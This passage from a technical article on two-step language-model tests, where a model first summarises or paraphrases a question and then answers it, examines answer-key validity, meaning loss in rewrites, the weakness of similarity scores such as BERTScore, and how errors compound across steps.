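Single-step paraphrase studies, such as those by Navarro Carranza and by Lunardi and colleagues, avoid these problems by rewording only the question and leaving the options unchanged. If a two-step test does the same, its answer key stays valid and the cause of each error is clearer. But the test no longer measures whether the model can preserve a list through a transformation, and the unchanged options may help the model answer correctly despite a bad summary.

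One way to apply the rule is to transform only the question stem, the part before the options, and have the program add the options back for the second step. This works for the planet question, but a model can't sensibly summarise "Which of the following is true?" without the options. Even a stem that makes sense alone may no longer fit its options after the transformation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating questions and answers separately can reveal the correct answer through grammatical gender, or produce options that don't continue the sentence.

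A second way is to let the model transform the whole item, then have the program replace the transformed options with the originals. The model can see which distinctions matter while it writes, and the tester can still inspect how it changed the options. If the program doesn't remove the transformed list, the answering model may receive two lists with conflicting labels. Seeing the options early also means the model could solve the question and put its answer in the summary.

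Both methods show the model the options before it answers. This matters most for reasoning models, which can work backwards from the options. Raman and colleagues found that models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. Letting a model reason before it sees the options reduces this advantage, but a reasoning model may start reasoning again once they appear.

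The third way is to drop the options and score the meaning of a free-text answer. In Chandak and colleagues' answer matching method, a second model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. "Jupiter" would then be correct whatever had happened to the letters. On hard mathematics problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (a Scott's π of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 when judging correctness without it. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

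Those results apply to questions with one specific answer. Removing the other questions cut the two datasets by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get the matcher to accept a vague reply or several answers at once.

Reattaching the options is more practical when a test has to use an existing benchmark in full. Answer matching is better for testing whether the intermediate text kept what the question needs, because the model can't use the options to infer missing information. The untransformed question then needs free-text scoring as well. Otherwise, removing the options could produce a drop like the 31 points on the medical questions even if the summary were perfect.

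## Changing the meaning of the question

A first step can change the meaning of the question while leaving the options and the reply instruction intact. The answering model may then solve the changed question correctly and in the right format but still score 0.

### Meaning defined by the task

Nearly any rewording shifts tone or emphasis a little, so it is hard to say when two texts mean the same thing. A two-step test can use the narrower standard that Romanou and colleagues apply, under which the correct answer must stay the same and the new text must keep everything needed to find it.

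Whether a change passes depends on the question. Suppose a reading test uses this museum notice:

> The museum is open every day except Monday. Tickets cost £8, but children under five do not pay. The price may rise in May.

A summary without the last sentence is enough to answer a question about opening days but not one about future prices. The table shows four small changes, each with a question whose answer it changes.

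| Change | Text after the first step | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | The museum is open every day. | On how many days a week is the museum open? | 6 | 7 |
| Dropped negation | Tickets cost £8, and children under five pay. | What do two adults and a three-year-old pay? | £16 | £24 |
| Changed number | Tickets cost £18. | What do two adults pay? | £16 | £36 |
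| Hedge turned into a statement | The price will rise in May. | Is a price rise certain? | No | Yes |

All four altered texts are fluent, and a model that sees only the altered version has no reason to doubt it.

The opposite fault is a paraphrase that solves part of the problem. For example, a paraphrase of "A train travels 60 km in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in km/h?" might change "45 minutes" to "three quarters of an hour", which converts the units. The answer is still 80 km/h and nothing is missing, so the paraphrase meets the definition, but the second step is now easier. This matters little if the tested model wrote the paraphrase, because it did the conversion itself. If another model wrote it, the tested model's score includes work it didn't do. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a milder case, in which a formal paraphrase expands "the Y"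 to "the YMCA" and so supplies knowledge that the original left to the reader.

### Why similarity scores miss small changes

A tester with thousands of intermediate texts can't read them all, so an automatic similarity score is tempting. Many of these scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, u and v:

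cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. BERTScore, another common measure, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so one changed word in a long sentence has little effect on the score. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives a second reason for the insensitivity, which is that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposite statements tend to occur in similar surroundings. For example, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar embeddings.

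*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this phrase to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original sentence. Negating the sentence gives a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reverses the meaning.

*LexFlip* (2026) tests such scores on French legal sentences, with edits that include dropping a negation, swapping "before" and "after", and multiplying an amount by ten. Let s₁ be the score of a sentence compared with itself, s₀ its score against an unrelated law, and sₑ its score against the edited version. The share of the score's working range that the edit uses up is

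(s₁ − sₑ) / (s₁ − s₀)

For one version of BERTScore, the three values were 1.000, 0.193 and 0.982, giving a share of 2.2%. None of the seven embedding and BERTScore variants exceeded 3.9%. A model trained to judge whether each sentence follows from the other did far better, at 67%. But its average score for a sentence compared with itself was only 0.784, so a tester who required a score near 1 would reject exact copies.

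Similarity measures can also miss changes in numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that BERTScore often rates financial statements with critically different figures as highly similar. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models and found that they generally do poorly at distinguishing figures such as 2% and 20%.

These results weaken some of the usual evidence that a rewrite preserves meaning. Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between their original and perturbed questions as such evidence, but the negated grant sentence scored higher. Chataigner and colleagues tried several similarity scores as filters for bad paraphrases and found that changing the BERTScore cut-off made little difference. The filter they chose, a sentence-embedding score above 0.75 combined with other checks, still accepted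 "the family for young kids" as a paraphrase of "the family with young kids".

### Shortened questions on GPQA Diamond

A small, informal experiment from 2025 directly tested a two-call task in which one model summarises a question and another answers it. GPT-4o summarised the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA graduate-level science benchmark, and left the answer options unchanged. The summaries averaged 49% of the original word count. GPT-4o-mini then answered the original and summarised questions in five runs, and o3-mini did so in three.

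The summaries lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 75% to 64%. GPT-4o-mini started at 41% and barely moved. It is tempting to conclude that stronger models are more sensitive to lost detail, but the weaker model also had less accuracy to lose. Suppose the summaries made a fraction d of the questions unanswerable, and a model with original accuracy a guessed among the four options on those questions. The expected loss would be

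d(a − 0.25)

o3-mini's loss of 11 points implies that d is 22%. With the same d, GPT-4o-mini would lose only about 3.5 points, which is no larger than the standard error of a 41% score on 198 questions. The same amount of damage could therefore explain both results.

How much a question was shortened did not predict the loss. GPT-4o-mini did about as well on questions cut to a fifth of their length as on those that GPT-4o had hardly shortened. This is not very surprising, because a summary can drop several sentences of background without changing what a question means, while deleting the single word "not" can reverse its meaning. The comparison was also not randomised, and difficult questions may be harder to shorten.

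BERTScore did not predict the loss either. o3-mini did worst on the summaries that scored closest to the originals, between 0.95 and 1.00, though there were only 12 of them. The average score was 0.90, and only two questions scored below 0.80. As a check, the experimenter compared "hello world!" with a string of random symbols and got 0.79. The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence on whether lost meaning caused the errors, because nearly all the summaries scored between that value and 1, and BERTScore can miss a reversed sentence.

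Rewording may account for part of o3-mini's loss. The experiment didn't test full-length paraphrases, but in *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 5 points on paraphrases that GPT-4o had also written. Another possibility is that o3-mini memorised GPQA questions in training, in which case it might do worse on any reworded version. The experimenter doubted this, partly because the smaller model showed no similar drop, but that model's low starting score makes the comparison weak. Sorting the summaries by hand into answerable and damaged ones would have helped separate these causes. The result also rests on one set of summaries from a single model, so it is better evidence that summaries can lower scores than of how much they lower them.

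### How often machine paraphrases are valid

Paraphrases don't have to leave anything out, but they are often flawed too. Chataigner and colleagues had people check 4,452 paraphrases of short passages from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote up to five versions of each passage for each of five kinds of change. A paraphrase counted as valid only if it made the requested kind of change, sounded natural and kept the meaning.

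The table shows the percentage of all paraphrases that were valid and the percentage that failed because they changed the question's meaning. The second figure is the invalid percentage multiplied by the proportion of failures that the annotators attributed to meaning.

| Requested change | GPT-4o: valid | GPT-4o: meaning changed | DeepSeek: valid | DeepSeek: meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
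| Formal style | 92.1 | 1.8 | 88.7 | 4.1 |
| Different prepositions | 82.2 | 2.0 | 65.0 | 2.4 |
| Synonyms | 76.7 | 9.5 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| African American English | 71.9 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 0.8 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33.4 | 20.8 | 38.5 | 10.6 |

Fewer than half of the failures were recorded as changes in meaning. Others broke the instructions in different ways. When asked to switch between active and passive, for example, the models often changed other words as well. The figures for changes in meaning may be too low, because each failure was recorded in only one category and a paraphrase that broke the instructions may also have changed the meaning. These figures are also partly subjective. For synonyms, agreement between two annotators was little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.23 for GPT-4o's paraphrases and 0.16 for DeepSeek's).

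The 99.8% preservation rate that GPT-5 reported for *Brittlebench* does not necessarily conflict with these rates, because it covers typos and other word-level edits, not paraphrases. A typo usually leaves the intended word recognisable, whereas a synonym replaces it with a word that may mean something else.

The studies also differ in how they judge whether a paraphrase preserves meaning. One paraphrase changed an engineering candidate "for" a software company to a candidate "from" one. Chataigner and colleagues count this as a change of meaning, and it does change the description of the candidate. But the benchmark asks about the two interviewers, and the answer to a question about them would stay the same, so the paraphrase could pass the task-based test. People also rated the actual paraphrases in *Brittlebench* highly, but a high rating on a five-point scale is easier to get than a pass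 on three separate requirements.

The 99.8% figure may be too high. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators in 94% of the cases they both judged. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a problem, most of the disagreements must have been cases where the annotators saw one. If the 94% refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, the annotators considered roughly 5% or more of the questions damaged.

The choice of generator also affects how often paraphrases preserve meaning, but a high preservation rate doesn't always mean the paraphrases are good. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether paraphrases of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, kept their meaning. Qwen2.5-3B preserved the meaning in 64.7% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B in 96.0%. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 98.7%, but scored only 0.48 for diversity, compared with about 0.9 for the two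 Qwen2.5 models, because many of its paraphrases were close to copies. In a two-step test, a model could likewise keep its final score high by barely carrying out the first step.

### Roles and scope in compressed text

*When Less is More* (2026) reports a setting in which a larger model was not the safer choice for the first step. The study trained Qwen and Llama models, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, to compress passages. A compressor turned each 256-token segment into 64, 16 or 4 embeddings, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model reconstructed the text from them. Nine compressors at three compression rates made 27 set-ups.

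The study scored the reconstructions in two ways. BLEU measures how many short word sequences they share with the original. A stricter check used questions about who did what to whom, what a pronoun referred to, or which thing a qualifier applied to. These questions detect errors like one in the paper, where "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny". The reconstruction keeps the topic and most of the words but reverses the exception.

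At the mildest compression, the largest models in both families had the best BLEU scores but the worst answers. The last two columns show accuracy on questions about passages from web pages.

| Compressor | BLEU | All relation questions, % | Roles, % | Scope of qualifiers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 83 | 87 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 69 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 82 | 87 | 78 |
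| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 64 | 62 | 64 |

The larger compressors were also more likely to replace a surprising statement in the source with common knowledge. On passages that contradicted well-known facts, such as one in which Einstein was born in France, the 3-billion-parameter Llama compressor kept the source's version in 83% of cases and the 90-billion-parameter one in 71%.

These gaps are puzzling because at a BLEU score of 0.97, most of the text should be word for word the same, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. Some of the difference arises because the study removed passages that all five Qwen compressors reconstructed well. All the compressors also used the same training settings, which may have suited the smaller ones better. But the pattern also appeared in ordinary question answering. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, the word-overlap score was 33% with the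 original passages, 24% with text from the smallest Qwen compressor and 15% with text from the largest.

This evidence is indirect for two-step tests because the compressors produced embeddings, not readable summaries. He and colleagues used models that wrote ordinary text and found that a larger compressing model helped considerably, though they tested models only up to about 7 billion parameters. The safer inference is that a fluent intermediate text, even one with a high overlap score, can still misstate roles and exceptions.

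### Changes in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the change from "may rise" to "will rise" in newer models. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as news and simplified the medical ones for patients. One radiology report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease outright.

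The certainty that a text x expresses is c(x). A rewrite z changes it by δ = c(z) − c(x), and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues compared c(x) and c(z) by asking gpt-5.4-mini which of the two unlabelled texts stated the main finding with more certainty. They asked twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. The table gives the distortion rates in percent.

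| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

On the scientific sentences, three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while gpt-5.4-nano and Llama did each about equally often. Part of the news effect may come from journalistic style, which favours phrases such as "scientists have discovered". However, only 23.9% of the human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals. The comparison is rough because the journalists did not work from the same instructions.

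Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news rewrites, compared with Haiku's 74.8%, but gpt-5.4, at 46.1%, was slightly worse than gpt-5.4-nano. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the average rate of certainty changes in scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the instructions did more to remove the bias towards certainty than to prevent changes.

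A distortion rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of answers would be wrong, because the rate includes slight differences, which people often disagree about. Agreement among 129 annotators was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), although gpt-5.4-mini matched the average human judgement better than a typical annotator did. The models also didn't answer any questions from the rewritten text. The difference between "may" and "will" is irrelevant to most questions about a museum's ticket prices, but one such change in a single rewrite is enough to reverse the answer to whether a study proved its claim. Repeated rewriting gives such changes more chances to occur.

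### Leaving things out and changing them

Summarising and paraphrasing can both introduce the errors in the museum table, but a paraphraser can always keep a detail by copying it, while a summariser with a word limit has to leave something out. It has to select the details that the answer needs, and a dense question may contain little that it can safely remove. In the train question, for example, the distance, the time and the requested unit are all necessary.

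A summariser also rewords what it keeps, which adds the risks of paraphrasing to those of omission. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) includes a case study of summaries that Qwen3-30B wrote for a software agent. When the agent failed, 66.7% of the summaries presented uncertain matters as definite, and 46.7% left out important information about approaches that had already failed. These percentages would fit a sample of only 15 cases, so they are imprecise. But in the wider experiments, summaries also affected the second step. The agent gave answers more often and got fewer of them right, especially when it could no longer see the original history.

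No published experiment has used the same models to write and answer both summaries and full-length paraphrases of the same questions. In the closest available results, o3-mini's performance fell more on summarised GPQA questions than models' performance did on paraphrased questions in *Brittlebench*. This is consistent with the expectation that summarising hurts performance more, but the models and benchmarks differ too much to show how much of the gap comes from what the summaries left out.

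## How errors combine across steps

The losses in a two-step test don't simply add up, because a model can answer correctly from a damaged summary, and a failed summary adds no further loss on a question the model would have got wrong anyway.

### A formula for the score

Four quantities describe the two-call version:

- s is the chance that the first step keeps everything the answer needs.
- a is the model's accuracy when it does.
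- r is the model's accuracy when it does not, which is the rate of recovery.
- f is the chance that the reply keeps the required output format, whatever happens elsewhere.

The expected score is

f[sa + (1 − s)r]

Suppose the first step preserves the information needed to answer the question 90% of the time. The model is correct on 85% of intact texts and 40% of damaged ones, and 95% of its replies keep the required format. The score is then 0.95 × (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40), or about 0.76. If the model got every damaged text wrong, the score would be about 0.73. On the original questions, with no format errors, it would be 0.85.

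Damaged texts account for (1 − s)(a − r), or 4.5 points, of the 8.5-point loss, and format errors account for the other 4.0. The factor a − r appears because damage lowers the score only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the one-prompt version, r can be nearly as high as a, in which case the quality of the summary has little effect on the score. The formula also has no term for a skipped first step, so it suits the two-call version better.

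Empirical estimates of s and r are rare, but crowdworkers' judgements in Inoue and colleagues' summarise-then-answer study give an s of about 0.73 and an r of about 0.31. On multiple-choice questions, r can fall below the accuracy of random guessing, for example when a summary drops the word NOT.

Different combinations of the four values can produce the same final score, so the score alone is not enough to work them out. A test with s = 0.75, r = 0.50 and no format errors would also score about 0.76, even though its first step damages two and a half times as many texts.

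The formula assumes that format errors strike intact and damaged texts equally often. That assumption fails if a summary that leaves out a fact tends to leave out the reply instruction as well. Let f₁ be the format rate for intact texts and f₀ the rate for damaged ones. The score is then

saf₁ + (1 − s)rf₀

Suppose the overall format rate is still 95%, but format errors occur only after damaged texts, so f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 0.5. The score rises from 0.765 to 0.785 because the format errors now affect answers that were mostly wrong already.

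Difficulty can link the two steps in a similar way. A dense question is harder to summarise and often harder to answer. If the first step mainly damages the hard questions, the intact ones are easier than average, so *a* will be higher than the model's accuracy on the full original set.

### Interaction depends on the scale

An interaction is the difference between the drop in score that two changes cause together and the drop expected from their separate effects. The expected drop depends on how we assume the separate drops combine. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions and 70% after either change alone. The table gives three predictions for its score after both changes.

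| Assumption | Calculation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The lost points add | 80 − 10 − 10 | 60% |
| Each change preserves the same share of right answers | 80 × (70/80)² | 61.25% |
| Each change multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor | Odds of 4, then 2.33, then 1.36 | 57.6% |

If the measured accuracy is 61%, the changes together did less harm than the additive rule predicts but slightly more than the multiplicative rule predicts. A tester could therefore use the same data to report that the changes partly cancel, under the additive rule, or that they reinforce each other, under the multiplicative rule. The odds version matters because logistic regression, a standard method for analysing right and wrong answers, uses that scale.

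The multiplicative rule is a natural starting point for sequential steps because it assumes that each change independently spoils a fixed share of right answers. No rule works well when accuracy is very low. If two changes each lower accuracy by 45 points from 80% when applied alone, adding the drops gives −10% for the combination and multiplying gives 15%, but random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%.

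### Pairs of perturbations

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes in sequence to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3-8B on the altered questions. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The second change usually added to the harm of the first and rarely offset it.

Romanou and colleagues do not compare these drops with an additive or multiplicative prediction, so the size of any interaction is uncertain. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful kind of padding lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and the most harmful word-level change lowered it by 8.5. These add up to 25 points, which suggests that the worst pair did more harm than the sum of its separate effects. But the losses on MMLU may be larger than these averages, and the worst pair may consist of two kinds of padding.

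The order of the changes also mattered. For example, if a program surrounds a prompt with quotation marks and then puts spaces around all punctuation, the quotation marks get spaces too, which doesn't happen in the reverse order. Order can also matter when a model makes the changes, since summarising a text and then translating it may give a different result from translating it first.

The effect of repeating a change can also depend on the type of change. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to prompts for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy declined fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect no matter how many were added, while quotation marks caused sharper drops as they accumulated.

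The paired experiment tested one model on one benchmark, and a program applied the changes instead of the model. It is good evidence that small harms can combine badly, but it can't be used to calculate a correction factor for summaries.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which tests robot-control models on simulated tasks under altered conditions, reports a more extreme case. One model, Cosmos Policy, succeeded in 97.5% of ordinary trials, 87.5% under one alteration and 99.2% under another. Both the additive and the multiplicative rule predict about 89% when the two alterations are combined, but the model succeeded in only 12.9% of those trials. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that scoring below the worst single result does not by itself prove an interaction, since independent failures also accumulate, but they cannot explain a gap this large.

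A simpler explanation, however, may be that the combination made seven of the benchmark's eight test tasks nearly impossible for any model. All five models in this comparison scored between 9% and 13% on the combination, and success on only one task in eight would give 12.5%. A two-step test can produce the same pattern if a summary removes both the answer options and the reply instruction, because no model could then answer in the required form.

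### When failures fall on the same questions

Two sources of error can also cause fewer errors together than their separate rates suggest. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, tested 12 models on translating ordinary-language requests into SQL database queries. They built three conversations around each of 514 queries. In the first, the request contained two linked ambiguities, and the model had to resolve one before the other made sense. In the second, the user withdrew or replaced part of the request midway. The third had both difficulties.

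On average, the models succeeded in 31% of the vague conversations, 41% of those with a changed request and 25% of those with both. If success under one difficulty were independent of success under the other, the combined rate would be the product of the first two, about 13%. The models beat that prediction by 10 to 13 points. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The covariance Cov(A, B) is positive when a model tends to succeed on the same items under both conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two failures largely overlap.

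The failures may overlap because all three conversations share the same underlying query, and a model that can't write that query will fail in all of them. Multiplying the two success rates counts this failure twice. The multiplicative rule corrects for this by dividing the product by the success rate on a plain version of the request, which the study did not include. If that rate were about 51%, the rule would predict 25%, which matches the observed average. The result therefore rules out independent failures, but it doesn't show that the two difficulties interact. A two-step test needs scores on the untransformed questions for the same reason.

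Other results in the study show how an early error can persist even when a later step is correct. The models registered the user's change of mind at least 94.9% of the time. Adding the ambiguity changed this rate by no more than 5 points but lowered accuracy on the revised query by 6 to 12 points.

In one conversation, the user asked which coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B both wrote queries that used the coach's own record, while the intended query used the team's record for the full season. When the user then asked for all years, both models correctly removed the date restriction but kept the wrong record, so their new queries were also wrong. Checking only this edit would not have revealed the error.

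### Four outcomes for each question

A tester can trace such errors by scoring each step separately and sorting every item into one of four groups. Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, did this for models that answer questions about sound. In one call, a model received a short recording of an everyday activity and chose a broad category, such as domestic activities. In a second call, it chose the specific activity, such as floor sweeping, given that category.

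The table applies the same grouping to 1,000 items from the worked example, before any format errors.

| Intermediate text | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps what is needed | 765 (both steps right) | 135 (second step fails) |
| Damaged | 40 (recovery) | 60 (both steps fail) |

These counts determine three of the four values in the formula. The first step succeeded in 900 of 1,000 cases, so s is 0.90. The model answered 765 of those 900 correctly, so a is 0.85. It answered 40 of the other 100 correctly, so r is 0.40.

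Olvera and colleagues call the lower-right group propagation errors, meaning that the mistake in the first call carried over into the second. Some of these items would have failed even from intact texts. If the 100 damaged items were no harder than the rest, the model would have got 15 of them wrong without the damage, so the damage would have caused only about 45 of the 60 errors. The recovery group includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how often the model recovered from the damage.

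In the audio study, the best models did better mainly because they made fewer errors in the first call, and they were not much better at recovering from one. In the worst models, an error in the first call nearly always led to an error in the second. Every model failed both calls more often on harder recordings, which would be expected if mistakes carried over, but also if those recordings were hard at either level of detail. A version of one model that reasoned at length before answering did not recover more reliably, and it failed both calls more often on the hardest recordings.

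The experiment also suggests that the content of the first step matters more than the number of steps. Of the 26 models, 25 did better when they chose the category and the activity in separate calls than when they chose both at once. Nearly all the models did worse when they instead had to list the sounds they heard before naming the activity. Olvera and colleagues point out that a category narrows the choice of activities, while listing the sounds is another task that can go wrong.

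This evidence comes from recordings, so it applies only indirectly to tests on text. The sorting was also easier than it would be for summaries, which have no answer key. Each recording had one correct category, so the first call's output could be checked against it.

### Repeated rewriting

Some systems rewrite a text many times, as when an agent summarises a history that already contains its earlier summaries. A simple model shows what can happen. Let qₙ be the share of texts that are intact after n rewrites, d the chance that a rewrite damages an intact text, and u the chance that it restores a damaged one. Then

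qₙ₊₁ = (1 − d)qₙ + u(1 − qₙ)

If rewrites never restore damaged texts, the losses compound. When each rewrite damages a fraction d = 0.10 of the intact texts, 59% of texts are intact after five rewrites and 35% after ten. If each rewrite also restores a fraction u = 0.20 of the damaged texts, the intact share levels off at u/(u + d), or 67%.

The curve can also be level when nothing is restored. If a third of the texts contain a fragile detail that the first rewrite always removes, and the others contain none, the intact share drops to 67% after the first rewrite and stays there. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to follow individual texts and see whether the damaged ones recover.

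*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied the longest chains. Models translated English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. The main ones were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, small models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each resulting text into individual facts and checked them against the original. The factuality score is the share of those facts that the original supports, so it penalises inventions and distortions more directly than omissions.

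One chain, through Thai, began with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus received a $50,000 fine because a rock had come loose from it. After 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it, and by round 100 the recipient was a small car. A check for the number 50,000 alone would have passed every version, even though the currency, the vehicle and the direction of the payment all changed.

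The rate of loss depended heavily on the language. On news articles, factuality fell more than four times as steeply through Thai as through French for Llama, and more than five times as steeply for Mistral. When the Thai chain switched randomly between the two models, the decline was close to that of the weaker model, Mistral, alone. Including a strong model in a chain may therefore do little to offset the errors of a weak one.

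In the most complex chains, factuality levelled off because it was already near zero. With French and Thai as intermediate languages and a randomly chosen model at each stage, it fell to 0.063 after ten rounds (30 translations) and 0.04 after 100. When text was repeatedly rephrased in English, the wording quickly moved away from the original, while factuality declined more steadily and was still falling at the hundredth round.

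When a model paraphrases text repeatedly, changes in certainty can level off or keep accumulating. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase their own output up to five times and measured how often claims came to sound more or less certain. On scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then stayed about the same. On radiology sentences, the share with raised certainty kept growing. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty barely changed.

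Even this growth was slower than independent errors would produce. If each paraphrase raised the certainty of 20% of the remaining sentences and none reversed the change, 67% of sentences would be affected after five paraphrases (1 − 0.8⁵). Either later paraphrases reversed some changes or, more simply, some sentences were much more vulnerable than others. Belem and colleagues note that the radiology sentences contained 4.84 expressions of certainty or doubt per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences, so later paraphrases had more to weaken. They suggest this may have contributed, but the experiment did not test it.

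A chain can also settle because texts converge on a model's habitual style. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and measured the length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity of the texts. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

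final value = I + b × initial value

If b is between −1 and 1, each further chain brings the value closer to I/(1 − b), called an attractor, whose strength is 1 − b. If b is 0.3 and I is 7, for example, the attractor is 10. A text that starts at 20 ends its first chain at 0.3 × 20 + 7 = 13 and its second at 0.3 × 13 + 7 = 10.9.

Rephrasing had weaker attractors than looser tasks such as continuing the text or taking inspiration from it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and soon fell close to zero. These properties describe style, so the results provide little direct evidence about whether answers are correct. But they show that a stable chain is not necessarily faithful, since texts that began far apart may have become stable by becoming alike.

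### How instructions and randomness affect the drift

An instruction to be accurate can hide how much a message tends to drift as models pass it on. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, repeated an experiment in which 15 model-driven agents passed a message down a line. The original prompt told each agent to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from its starting version significantly faster.

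The audit also reports no statistically significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). This is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike, because the estimated difference was imprecise and, at 0.044, four times the 0.011 between the groups with and without the accuracy instruction. The audit also measured drift by cosine similarity, which can miss a reversed meaning.

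Mohamed and colleagues found a similar effect in translation, where translations kept more of the facts when the prompt was stricter about preserving every detail. The result of a two-step test therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model. The same model may have different values of s for "summarise this" and "summarise this without losing anything needed for the answer".

Reducing the randomness of the output helped in one study and hurt in another. In French translation chains at a temperature close to zero, Llama's factuality fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. But Belem and colleagues found that single rewrites changed the certainty of a claim 9% to 20% more often, depending on the model, when the models always chose the most likely next word. Most of the additional changes made the claim more certain. A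 low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely wording, which preserves facts only if that wording is accurate.

### When a later step can repair the damage

A model can recover information lost in the first step only if it has another source for it. In the one-prompt version, it can use the original question. In the two-call version, it may find the missing fact elsewhere in the rewritten text, infer it from the answer options, or have already learned it in training.

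General knowledge helps repair some questions more than others. For example, it can show that the noble-gas question is missing the word NOT, but not that a summary has changed the price of a museum ticket.

Longer reasoning only partly compensates for errors in the input. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions containing typos, missing function words or extra spaces. This raised its overall accuracy, but reduced the loss caused by the changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Most words in those prompts were still recognisable, so a summary that omits a fact should be harder to repair.

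Losses are most likely to compound when a text contains many details that a rewrite can alter, each new rewrite can alter the details that survived the last, and the original is unavailable. They tend to level off when the first rewrite removes most of the fragile details, or when almost nothing correct remains. An ordinary two-step test has only one rewrite, so the value of s for that rewrite matters far more than any long-run trend. The score also depends on whether the second step has any source from which to recover lost details.

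## When rewriting the input first improves the answer

Several methods for improving a model's answers use the same two steps as the tests described so far. The best known is Rephrase and Respond, which Deng and colleagues published in 2023. It raised GPT-4's average accuracy on ten tasks from 65% to 90%.

### Rephrase and Respond

The method assumes that a question can be clear to people but ambiguous to a model. When asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, GPT-4 might reply that August is an odd month. Its explanations suggest it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Rephrasing the question gives the model a chance to settle on a meaning before it answers.

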